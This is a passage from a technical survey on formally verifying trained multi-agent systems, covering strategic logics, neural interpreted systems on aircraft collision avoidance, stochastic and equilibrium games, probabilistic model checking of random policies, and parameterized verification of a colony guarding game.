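A companion operator, ⟦A⟧ p, means that the coalition A cannot prevent p. This is weaker than saying that the other players can force p. For example, suppose p means "both players make the same move". The agent cannot force a match in the next round, since the opponent may pick the other move, so ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ NEXT p is false. But whichever move the opponent picks, the agent has one that matches it, so ⟦opponent⟧ NEXT p is true.

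Strategy logic goes further by giving strategies names, so that a formula can refer to the same strategy more than once:

THERE IS s such that
(FOR EVERY t, s against t gives NEXTⁿ (agent's total ≥ n − 1))
AND (THERE IS t such that s against t gives ALWAYS (both cooperate))

Here s is a strategy for the agent and t is one for the opponent. The formula is true if a single strategy both protects the agent from lasting exploitation and allows permanent cooperation with a suitable partner. Tit-for-tat is such a strategy. ATL can express each requirement separately, but different strategies could then satisfy them, such as always defecting for the first and always cooperating for the second.

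This extra expressiveness makes model checking slower. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that checking ATL on a finite model takes polynomial time, while checking ATL* takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For strategy logic, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the worst-case time. These results apply to players who remember the whole history.

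### When the agent has no choice left

When a deterministic network chooses the agent's moves, the agent's strategy is fixed. In a two-player game with no chance events, each sequence of opponent moves then leads to exactly one course of play. The opponent can therefore force p after n rounds exactly when p is true after n rounds on at least one path, which is the formula EXⁿ p in bounded computation tree logic. To prove that the opponent cannot force p, a verifier shows that p is false after n rounds on all paths. The methods for a fixed number of rounds already do this, and any counterexample is a list of moves the opponent can use to exploit the agent.

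The question of what a player or coalition can force remains if someone other than the trained agent still has a choice, if chance affects the outcome, or if the agent's own rules permit several actions. In a five-player game of Harvest with one trained agent, for example, we might ask whether one of the other four players can strip the field even if the remaining three try to stop it. Finding one path on which the field is stripped does not answer this, because the three may be able to avoid that path.

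### Memory and information

The search for a path assumes that the opponent can carry out any sequence of moves, but an opponent might see only the last round and follow a fixed rule. Against tit-for-tat, the last round has four possible outcomes, so play must start repeating within a few rounds. Such an opponent cannot produce an irregular sequence of twenty moves, so it cannot exploit the agent with the secret sequence, although an opponent that can count rounds can do so.

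What an opponent can force also depends on what it knows. If that agent came in two versions, each with a different secret sequence, an opponent could exploit either one if it knew which it faced. An opponent that doesn't know has no plan that is sure to work, because only the first twenty moves count and they cannot match both sequences. Logicians call a strategy uniform if it makes the same move in all situations that look the same to the player. The opponent has no uniform strategy that forces exploitation. A logic that also allows non-uniform strategies would count the opponent as able to force it, even though the opponent could succeed only by guessing correctly.

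Assuming that the opponent has full memory and information is cautious in a safety proof, since a guarantee against such an opponent also holds against weaker ones. Assuming the same about the agent is risky, because the proof may then depend on facts the agent cannot observe.

### Neural interpreted systems

Akintunde and colleagues developed the first method for verifying strategic properties of systems with neural components. In their model, called a neural interpreted system, each agent perceives through a neural network and acts according to written rules. An agent's local state consists of a private state and a percept, which is the network's latest output. In each step, every agent picks an action that its rules permit in its local state. The actions change the environment and the agents' private states, and each network then produces a new percept from the new situation. As in the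 earlier encodings, the networks and the update rules must be piecewise linear.

The properties use ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and ⟦A⟧ with a fixed number of steps. To check that a pilot can make two aircraft safe after one second, the verifier searches for a starting state in which she cannot. Suppose each of the two pilots has two possible accelerations. The first pilot fails if, whichever acceleration she chooses, the other pilot has a reply that leaves the aircraft unsafe. The program therefore contains one copy of the next state for each of her accelerations, and a yes-or-no variable in each copy selects the other pilot's reply. Each further second doubles the number of copies, so the program contains 32 copies of the final state after five seconds.

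These counts are for the monolithic encoding. The compositional encoding needs a separate program for every combination of replies, or 4 programs for one second, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion for four.

Akintunde and colleagues tested both encodings on a version of VerticalCAS in which both aircraft receive advisories. Each aircraft has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 nodes, and the current advisory determines which accelerations its pilot may choose. One aircraft, the ownship, initially descends at 5 feet per second, while the other, the intruder, climbs at the same rate. The aircraft count as safe if they are more than 100 feet apart vertically. The first property is that the ownship's pilot has a strategy to make them safe after k seconds. The table shows the monolithic encoding's running time for this property, in seconds. Its columns show the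 intruder's starting altitude relative to the ownship, which could vary by 2 feet either way.

| k | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 9.63 | 9.22 |

The times show how long it took to reach a verdict, which may be that no strategy works. From 50 feet, for instance, no strategy can succeed within one second, because even the strongest accelerations in the model widen the gap to only 74 feet. In the two easier cases, the intruder starts well above the ownship and the aircraft are already moving apart. From −30 feet, the aircraft would cross each other's altitude after about three seconds if neither pilot reacted.

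The compositional encoding never produced a result for horizons beyond three seconds. Akintunde and colleagues consider it the better choice for the two lower starts, where it can stop as soon as one program yields a counterexample, but their figures only partly support this. For the first property with a three-second horizon, it took 104 seconds from −30 feet when run in parallel, but timed out from 10 feet, where the monolithic encoding succeeded.

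The second property is that the intruder's pilot cannot prevent the aircraft from being safe after k seconds. It follows from the first but does not imply it, as in the example of matching moves. With the monolithic encoding, checking either property took almost the same time, except when starting from −30 feet with k = 3, where the second took 907 seconds.

A positive verdict on the first property shows that a suitable acceleration exists in each situation, but not that the pilot could tell which acceleration that is. Her local state contains her own climb rate and the last advisory, but not the other aircraft's altitude. Strategies in the paper are non-uniform, so she may choose differently in two situations that look the same to her.

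### Games with chance

In the earlier example, neither player can force a match, but either can produce one with probability ½ by flipping a coin. Stochastic games extend the idea of ability to such random strategies and to environments with chance events. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the central quantity is the value, the expected reward that one player can guarantee whatever the other does.

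*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) computes this value for two agents that perceive a continuous environment through neural networks. Each network is a classifier with a finite number of outputs, so it divides the environment into regions where its output stays the same. The algorithm gives each region a provisional value. For every pair of actions, it then adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the region where play continues, and it solves the resulting table for the best probabilities with which to choose each action. The result becomes the region's new value. If different points of a region lead to different values, the algorithm splits the region. Repeating these steps brings the values as close to the true ones as desired. In one example, two cars look for parking spots in a square area, and the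 network assigns each position to one of 16 cells.

The strategies in this method may depend on the full state of the game, including facts that an agent's network does not output. Yan and colleagues made this assumption because no general algorithm existed for agents with partial information. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) drops the assumption for one of the two players, but reports that its method takes a lot of computation. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024) do a longer calculation before play, so that each agent solves only one linear program at each stage. In their model, one agent sees only what its network outputs, while the other knows the full state.

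### What holds in equilibrium

ATL and zero-sum games treat everyone outside the coalition as an adversary. This can be too pessimistic. When two aircraft meet, for example, the other pilot also wants to avoid a collision. An alternative is to assume the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to the same two-aircraft scenario. In equilibrium, the aircraft could reach a safe distance sooner than the zero-sum analysis suggested. The method starts from a single state, works out every possible course of play, and runs the networks only to find the percepts along the way. It therefore works with any type of network, but its result covers only that state, whereas a linear program can cover a range of starting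 states. The number of states also grows quickly with the length of play. When the pilots' trust in the advisories was partly random, the model had 251 states for two seconds and 36,639 for four, and the larger model took 25 minutes to build.

The results also depend on the pilots' assumed goals. When the rewards included fuel savings, the pilots in equilibrium followed every advisory over two or three seconds but disregarded 20 to 25 percent over four seconds. Yan and colleagues show that when a game has several equilibria, choosing the best one separately at each later stage can produce an arbitrarily bad result for the whole game.

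Rational verification checks whether a formula is true in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib et al., 2020) describes EVE, a tool that does this for finite models in which each player's goal is an LTL formula. Suppose each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma wants the other to cooperate in every round. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium because both get what they want. Two players that always defect are also in equilibrium because neither can change the other's behavior. "Both cooperate forever" is therefore true in some equilibrium but not in all of them. EVE assumes the players can observe everything. With limited information and more than two players, even the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable.

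If one of two players is a fixed deterministic network, only the opponent can still optimize, so we can check deterrence by computing the most the opponent can score. Against tit-for-tat, the opponent can score at most 3n + 2 over n rounds, by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. Any agent that always punishes defection guarantees the same limit, because after each round in which the opponent scores 5, it scores at most 1 in the next. An opponent can exceed this limit against Tit for Two Tats in matches of three or more rounds by defecting every other round, which averages 4 points per round. If the state includes the opponent's running total, the limit is an ordinary property of all paths. A looser limit, such as 3n + 10, would also admit agents that punish late but thoroughly.

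*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses estimates instead of proof so that its method can be applied more widely. It trains all players by reinforcement learning in games whose rules they do not know, then estimates from fresh runs how often each player reaches its goal. To test for equilibrium, it searches for a strategy that would improve one player's result. If a limited search finds none, a better strategy may still exist, just as retraining KataGo did not rule out new successful adversaries.

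### What current tools accept

Most tools for strategic logics need a model with a finite number of states, but users don't have to list the states themselves. In EVE, for example, they describe each agent in a compact modeling language, and the tool derives the states and transitions. To check whether a coalition can keep the game in safe states forever, a tool can start with the set of all safe states and repeatedly delete any state from which the coalition has no move that is sure to stay in the set, until nothing changes. For example, it might check whether the agent can avoid ever cooperating while the opponent defects. Only CD is unsafe. From each of the other three states, the agent can defect and reach DC or DD, so the tool deletes nothing more and the agent can meet the goal. If the goal is permanent mutual cooperation, only CC is safe. The opponent can leave CC by defecting, so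 the tool deletes it, which leaves no states from which the agent can force the goal.

ATL*AS, a tool by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, is the first to verify properties in the full logic ATL* over endless play. It stores sets of states in compressed form, which made it much faster than listing the states one by one. Such a tool can check a trained network only as a table of its outputs for every possible input, which is feasible if the agent sees just the last few rounds.

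Neural networks can also help search for strategies. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose strategies and a model checker to test them. The strategies are short lists of conditional rules, such as "if the opponent has just defected, defect; otherwise cooperate", whose conditions are limited in size. On a benchmark drawn from 4,211 problems, the combination was right in 92 percent of cases, and it handled models with up to 50 states and coalitions of up to 11 agents. Any strategy the checker accepts is guaranteed to work, but if the language model finds no way to exploit an agent, one may still exist.

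*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) calls verification of systems that combine neural networks with written rules underexplored. The table shows how each method treats a trained network.

| Method | Kind of answer | Trained network as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| ATL*AS | proof for a finite model | only as a table |
| EVE | proof for a finite model | only as a table |
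| Aruta and colleagues | proof if a strategy is found | no, the network only proposes strategies |
| Akintunde and colleagues | proof for a few steps | yes, if piecewise linear |
| Yan and colleagues, zero-sum games | value within a chosen error | as a classifier for perception |
| Yan and colleagues, equilibria | equilibrium from one starting state | as a classifier for perception |
| Adalat and colleagues | statistical estimate | learned policies, tested by sampling |

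Akintunde and colleagues' model can represent a fully neural agent, although they designed it for agents with neural perception and written action rules. The network can compute the action, and the written rule then permits only that action. The network also receives its own previous percept, so it can store a hidden state there. The one-number agents from the earlier sections would fit this format. Yan and colleagues' models allow only a finite number of percepts, so they cannot store a hidden number that can take infinitely many values.

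## Random policies and guarantees that hold with high probability

The policies in the earlier proofs always choose the same action in the same situation. Many trained policies instead draw each action at random from a distribution that the network computes. The usual last step is the softmax function, which turns the network's scores z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ))

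A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, because e^z is positive for every score z. If the score for cooperating is 6.9 higher than the score for defecting, the agent still defects with a probability of about 0.1 percent. Therefore, no softmax policy satisfies "never defects first" or "always punishes defection", however long it is trained.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) lists adversarial environments, symmetries and trade-offs among the reasons to use a random policy. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor and follow the same deterministic rule may block each other forever, while random choices soon separate them.

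### Always taking the likeliest action

The simplest remedy is to make the policy deterministic by always taking the most probable action. The methods from the earlier sections then apply unchanged, but the proof covers only the deterministic policy, so the agent must use that policy after verification.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed how much this changes the result for three trained policies.

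| Game and event | Likeliest action only | Policy as trained |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The deterministic version of the policy never collides, but the policy as trained is certain to collide eventually. The trained policy may still play well, because the property being checked had no time limit, and even a tiny chance of collision at each step makes a collision certain if play continues long enough.

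Removing the randomness can also make behavior worse. Suppose two Generous Tit-for-Tat players each cooperate with probability 1/3 after the other defects. If one defects by accident, the feud ends after two retaliations on average. If each player instead always takes its most likely action, it answers every defection with a defection, as in ordinary tit-for-tat, and the feud never ends.

### Replacing "never" with a limit

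The alternative is to keep the policy and weaken the property. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can state that an event has at most a given probability. With m = 1 for a defection by the agent and f = 0 if the opponent has not defected before, a limit of 1 percent over 200 rounds becomes

P≤0.01 (EVENTUALLY within 200 rounds (m = 1 AND f = 0))

If the agent has the same chance p of an unprovoked defection in every round, the chance of at least one in 200 rounds is 1 − (1 − p)^200. For p = 0.1 percent, this is about 18 percent. To stay within the 1 percent limit, p can be at most about 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000 rounds. Cooperating then has to score about 9.9 points more than defecting. In an endless game, no fixed p above zero is small enough, so the limit has to cover a finite number of rounds.

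A real agent's chance of defecting varies from round to round, but for "never defects first" we can still calculate the total exactly. Until one player defects, only one history is possible. We can run the network through 200 rounds of mutual cooperation, read off its chance of defecting in each round, and compute

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₀₀)

This also works for recurrent networks. It covers every opponent because the worst case is an opponent that always cooperates. Any other opponent releases the agent from its obligation at some point.

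"Always punishes defection" is harder to verify because the agent's random moves give each round four possible outcomes instead of two, which increases the number of histories.

### Probabilistic model checking with COOL-MC

If the number of states is manageable, a probabilistic model checker can calculate such probabilities. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool that does this for trained networks, using the established model checker Storm. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, queries the network for its action, and adds only the states this action can lead to. It repeats this in each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, in which only chance decides what happens next. Storm then computes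 the probability of the event in this chain.

The original tool always took the most likely action, but Gross and Spieker's version includes every action to which the policy gives a positive probability. If the policy picks an action with probability 0.3, and that action leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state.

The probability of an event within k steps follows from the probability within k − 1 steps. For an agent with a 0.1 percent chance of defecting against a cooperator, the rule is

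Pₖ = 0.001 + 0.999 × Pₖ₋₁

Starting from P₀ = 0, this gives 0.001 after one round, 0.001999 after two and about 0.181 after 200.

COOL-MC only queries the network, so it works with networks of any size, but it can handle only a limited number of states. Gross and colleagues tested it on a task in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full model has about 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Fixing the policy reduced the number of transitions to 29 million. The tool then needed 52 minutes to build the chain and less than four minutes to check it. On a 12 × 12 grid, the check failed.

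The method also requires a finite number of states and a policy without memory, which rules out recurrent agents.

### Several trained agents

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends COOL-MC to agents that take turns. The state records whose turn it is, and a small program passes each state to that agent's network. The rest of the tool can then treat the group as a single policy. Gross tested the method on networks with two or four layers of 256 nodes.

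| Game | Agents | Result | States in chain | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 20 health points | 2 | agent 1 uses its healing item: 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 |
| Pokémon, 5 health points | 2 | agent 1 wins: 0.34 | 213 | 14 |
| Bandit game | 100 | agent 1 loses: 0 | 100 | 296 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | agent 2 marks three cells in a given order: 1 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Coin Collection | 3 | agents collide: 0.36 | 199 | 47 |

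The calculation for a complete Pokémon battle, starting from 100 health points, did not finish within 24 hours. Fixing the policies still helped a great deal. Without fixed policies, the model of the 20-point endgame had 31.5 million states and exceeded the available memory.

In the bandit game, where agents take turns choosing between a safer and a riskier option, ordinary model checking could handle only 23 agents. The chain for 100 agents has just 100 states and 100 transitions, which makes that result less impressive than it sounds. The trained agents acted almost deterministically, so there was essentially one course of play to check. Agents whose choices led to many different situations would produce a much larger chain.

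Coin Collection comes closest to the behavior that matters in a social dilemma. Three agents collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid and can attack a neighbor, and each attack has a 40 percent chance of success. Gross found that the second agent has a 0.1 percent chance of being knocked out and that the other two are never knocked out. One could compute the probability of an unprovoked attack in the same way by adding a variable that records who attacked first.

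These results apply only to the particular agents playing each other, and only if each always takes its most likely action. The agents also see the full state when they move, but in the prisoner's dilemma, the player who moves second in the model would have to choose without seeing the other's move. Gross considers it straightforward to restrict what agents see.

A computed probability also depends on the probabilities in the model. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) calculates that a policy for maintaining three bridges has a 3.5 percent chance of violating a safety requirement over 20 years, but warns that the model's deterioration rates are artificial. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rules are known exactly, so the main uncertainty is how the opponent plays.

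### Upper bounds for continuous states

Bacci and Parker divide continuous states into regions, because a tool cannot query the network in every state. They use mixed-integer linear programs to find the range of the network's scores in each region. These ranges give limits on the probability of each action, for example between 20 and 40 percent for braking. If the limits are too far apart, the method splits the region. A model checker then uses the least favorable probabilities within the limits to compute an upper bound on the chance of failure from any starting state.

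The bound can be far too high. Bacci and Parker tested a policy that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, the bound on its failure probability was 63 percent, but with octagonal regions it was zero, so the policy was safe. For an agent that balances a pendulum, they needed more than an hour to compute a bound of 5.7 percent over six steps. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 nodes.

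### Guarantees from sampling

Statistical model checking runs the system many times with random choices, counts how often an event occurs, and calculates a confidence interval for its probability, all without building the state space. As D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, a 95 percent interval guarantees that if we repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value.

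An agent with failure rate p passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.005 percent, this probability falls to 5 percent after about 60,000 trials. If we see no failure in that many trials, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.005 percent.

What happens in one round of a match usually affects the next, so the rounds are not independent and it is safer to count whole matches. To show that at most 1 percent of 200-round matches contain a failure, we need 299 matches without a failure. That is 59,800 rounds, almost the same amount of play, but the result now holds even if the agent's failure rate varies from round to round.

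Testing against many opponents requires more matches per opponent. If an agent failed slightly more than 1 percent of the time against each of 100 opponents, it would pass about five of the 299-match tests by luck. To be 95 percent confident in all 100 results together, we can allow each test an error probability of only 0.05 percent, which takes 757 matches per opponent.

### RNN-ProVe

RNN-ProVe, Marzari and Marchesini's sampling method for recurrent agents, estimates the share of feasible hidden states in which the agent chooses the wrong action. Its error margin ε has to allow for mistakes by the classifier that judges feasibility, so it is the sum of three parts:

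ε = measured error rate of the classifier + uncertainty about that error rate + sampling error

The number of samples needed to keep either of the last two parts below a value e is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

where δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. For example, Marzari and Marchesini consider a total margin of 5 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence. If the classifier's measured error rate is 1 percent, 2 points remain for each of the other parts, and each requires about 10,400 samples.

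For a multi-agent test, they used BoxPushing, in which two agents have to push a large box together and each sees only the cell in front of it. The property requires both to push when they stand in front of the box. An agent that fails to do so wastes its partner's effort, although the two share a reward and have no incentive to free-ride. With 99 percent confidence, the results were:

| Grid | Hidden numbers per agent | Estimated violations | Error margin |
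|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 points |
| 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 points |

Each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds. Both margins are larger than the estimates, so the true rates could be anywhere from zero to about 3 and 4 percent, respectively. The method checks each agent separately and reports the worse rate. Since a push fails if either agent fails, the joint failure rate could be up to twice the reported rate.

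The margins may also be too small. They include the classifier's error rate on a test set, but the estimate uses only the hidden states that the classifier accepted. On the larger grid, it accepted about 65,000 of a million sampled hidden states. The classifier for one of the agents had an error rate of 0.77 percent. If it made errors at that rate on the million samples and all of them were false acceptances, about 7,700 of the 65,000 accepted states would be infeasible, or almost 12 percent, which is far more than the stated margin allows for.

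Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that RNN-ProVe is poorly suited to very rare failures. By their formula, estimating a rate to within 0.005 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 740 million samples, even with a perfect classifier. Under the rule for trials without a failure, just 60,000 samples are enough to show that the rate is below 0.005 percent, but the rule no longer applies once a failure occurs.

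### Which opponents does the number cover?

Marzari and Marchesini argue that exact worst-case verification is a poor fit for recurrent agents, even apart from the computation it requires. A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish an agent that fails after one history in a million from one that fails after one in ten. Developers can make that distinction with a failure rate, which they can also use to compare policies or find the situations in which a policy is weakest.

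But the rate depends on who the agent is playing. Suppose an agent punishes every defection, except that it has a 5 percent chance of failing to do so after one particular sequence of ten opponent moves that ends in a defection. An opponent that chooses each move by coin flip produces this sequence about once in 1,024 rounds, so only about 0.9 percent of 200-round matches contain an unpunished defection, which is within a 1 percent limit. An opponent that repeats the sequence throughout the match gives the agent 19 chances to fail, and the probability of at least one unpunished defection rises to 62 percent.

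More samples from the same opponents would not correct this, since 0.9 percent is the right figure for them. Sampling works for the agent's random choices and for chance events in the environment because their probabilities are known. An opponent's moves have no fixed distribution, especially if the opponent has studied the agent. A guarantee for unknown opponents should therefore treat their moves as non-determinism and use probabilities only for the rest.

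If the model is small enough, a model checker can compute the worst case exactly by choosing, at each step, the opponent move that leads to the highest probability of failure. COOL-MC already calculates best and worst cases for policies that leave several actions open, and leaving the opponent's moves open produces the same kind of model. An agent that sees the last ten rounds can see about a million different ten-round histories, which is roughly the number of states in the obstacle task on the 10 × 10 grid.

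For larger models, D'Argenio and colleagues sample strategies as well as runs. Each strategy is a 32-bit number, and a hash of that number and the current state determines the action, so the program need not store the strategy as a table. To apply this to opponents, one simulates matches against many random strategies and keeps the most damaging one, which gives a lower bound on the worst case. D'Argenio and colleagues note that sampling cannot give an upper bound, because it may have missed the best strategy. Against the agent with the secret sequence of twenty moves, a random strategy has about a one-in-a-million chance of playing that sequence, no better than choosing each move by coin flip.

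A trained adversary like the one that beat KataGo searches more efficiently because it learns from each attempt, but it also gives only a lower bound.

Testers can also look for situations in which failure seems likely. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) does this for agents that share a reward and estimate how much of it they will collect. If one agent's estimate from a starting position is 100 points and its partner's is 20, at least one of them must be wrong. The paper's method, DisQ, runs a test only if the gap between the estimates exceeds a threshold. Calculating the gap takes one pass through each network and no simulation. In most configurations of four test environments, DisQ found more failures than random testing or a genetic search.

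The selected tests overrepresent difficult situations, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary play. DisQ also counts any unusually low reward as a failure, though the cause may be one agent's incompetence rather than poor coordination. It would be hard to use in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players have separate rewards and their estimates can differ even when nothing is wrong. Because DisQ examines only starting positions, it can miss a breakdown in cooperation later in the match.

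## A social dilemma verified for any number of players

The guarantees so far hold only for a fixed number of players. A policy that works in a small group can fail in a larger one, as happened with the selfish apple collectors that Willis and colleagues trained. A developer who doesn't know how many agents will take part would have to repeat the proof for every possible number.

Parameterized verification avoids this by checking whether a property is true for every number of agents at once. Researchers first developed it for agents that follow written rules, such as robot swarms. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends it to agents with neural networks and tests it on a social dilemma.

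### The guarding game

In the game, a colony needs at least one guard in every round. Each agent either guards or rests, and has a health score between 0 and 4 that starts at 3.

| Agent's round | Change in health |
|---|---|
| Guards | −2 |
| Rests while another agent guards | +1, up to a maximum of 4 |
| Rests while nobody guards | −3 |

An agent whose health reaches 0 expires and can no longer act. Guarding corresponds to cooperation and resting to defection, since each agent does better by resting while another guards. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by guarding when nobody else guards, because it then loses 2 points instead of 3.

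The agents follow the design of Akintunde and colleagues, in which a neural network handles perception and a written rule determines which actions are allowed. The network takes only the agent's own health as input and has two hidden layers of four ReLU nodes. Its two outputs estimate the long-run value of guarding and of resting. The resulting percept is "willing to guard", "can only rest" or "expired". The rule allows a willing agent either to guard or to rest.

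Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns to estimate the value of each action. The network learned by playing four-agent games against exact copies of itself.

### One agent that stands for all the others

All agents in the model come from one template, with the same network, rule and starting state, so a property holds for any two agents if it holds for agents 1 and 2.

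The model also restricts how agents affect each other. An agent's next state can depend on its own state, its own action and the set of actions that occurred in the round, but not on how many agents took each action. In the guarding game, for example, one guard protects the colony just as well as fifty would.

These two restrictions make it possible to replace everyone except agents 1 and 2 with a single "zero-one" agent. For each possible state, it records whether none of the other agents are in that state or at least one is. At the start of the guarding game, all the others have health 3, so the record is {3}. The first round can change it in four ways:

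| First round | New record |
|---|---|
| All the others guard | {1} |
| Some of the others guard and some rest | {1, 4} |
| All the others rest, but agent 1 or 2 guards | {4} |
| Everyone rests | {0} |

With five possible health scores, the record is always one of 31 nonempty sets, however many agents it represents. A colony of 100 agents has 5^100 (about 8 × 10^69) combinations of health scores.

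This abstraction gives the right verdict because it includes every relevant course of play and adds none. If we record which health scores occur among the agents other than 1 and 2 after each round in a colony of three or more, the record is a possible path in the abstract model. Agents 1 and 2 fare the same in the colony and the model because the same actions occurred. A property that is true on all abstract paths is therefore true on all paths in every colony of at least three. The verifier checks a colony of two separately because it has no other agents to record.

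Conversely, every course of play in the abstract model can happen in a large enough colony. In each round, a group of agents with the same health can split in two as some guard and others rest, so 2ᵏ other agents are enough to fill every group for k rounds. A counterexample in the abstract model is therefore a real counterexample for some colony, whereas the boxes used in bound propagation can produce false alarms.

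Adding an agent also never removes a possible course of play for agents 1 and 2, since the new agent can copy another agent without changing the set of actions. As the colony grows, a property that needs to hold on only one path therefore stays true once such a path exists, and a property that must hold on every path stays false once some path violates it.

Kouvaros and colleagues call a number an emergence threshold for a property if every colony of at least that size has the property. For a property of two agents that must hold on all paths, 3 is a threshold if the abstract model has the property; otherwise, there is no threshold. For a property that must hold on at least one path, the verifier looks for the smallest colony that can match the abstract model for the required number of rounds. If that colony has the property, its size is a threshold; otherwise, no colony has the property.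 The formulas use the bounded branching-time logic from the section on fixed horizons, so each verdict covers a fixed number of rounds.

### How many agents a colony needs

The first property is that at least two agents are alive after k rounds on some path. The table shows the time in seconds taken to check this property on an ordinary desktop computer, with a limit of one hour.

| Agents | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
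|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 (false) | 5.49 (false) | 61.47 (false) |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

Two agents can survive two rounds, so the threshold for k = 2 is 2. For three, four and five rounds, it is 3. The first two rows are enough to establish this for colonies of every size. Kouvaros and colleagues included the other rows to show that checking larger colonies directly becomes too slow. Checking five rounds took far less time with four agents than with three, but with six agents the verifier could no longer finish checking four rounds.

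The failure with two agents follows from the numbers in the game and would occur with any network. If one agent guards in the first round, the two have health 1 and 4. The healthier one must guard next, which leaves both at 2. In the third round, any agent that guards drops to 0, and if neither guards, both drop to 0. If both guard in the first round, both are left at 1, and at least one dies in the second round.

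Three agents can take turns. Over three rounds, each loses 2 points once and gains 1 point twice, so it breaks even.

| Round | Guard | Health of A | Health of B | Health of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The health scores after round 5 are the same as after round 2, so this path is a lasso. If the network can output the guard action at health 3 and 4, three agents can survive forever, but the published proof stops at five rounds.

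The second property requires survival on all paths, and fails after one round. If everyone rests in the first round, they all drop from 3 to 0. This can happen in a colony of any size, so there is no emergence threshold. Checking the abstract model took the following times, in seconds, for different numbers of agents named in the formula.

| Named agents | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
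|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 3.60 | over 3,600 | 16.90 | 20.59 | over 3,600 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 16.03 | over 3,600 | 42.74 | 2,196.70 | over 3,600 |

The answer is not in real doubt despite the timeouts, because agents that die in the first round are still dead in the third and the sixth. The paper describes this property as "at least m agents are alive", where m is the number of named agents, but the formula has to hold for any choice of m agents, so it requires every agent in the colony to be alive. Both versions fail here because no agents survive on the path where they all rest.

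### Survival without reciprocity

The path on which everyone dies exists because the written rule allows a willing agent to rest. Forcing every willing agent to guard would be worse. All agents start out willing and equally healthy, so they would all guard in the first round and their health would drop to 1. In the second round they would again all act alike, and everyone would die whether they guarded or rested. Identical deterministic agents in identical situations cannot take turns, which is also why the two robots block each other in a corridor.

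The open choice therefore makes survival possible, but nothing in the agents ensures that they choose well. The positive result shows only what three agents could achieve with perfect coordination. Because the model contains no probabilities, it cannot be used to determine how likely the trained agents are to coordinate.

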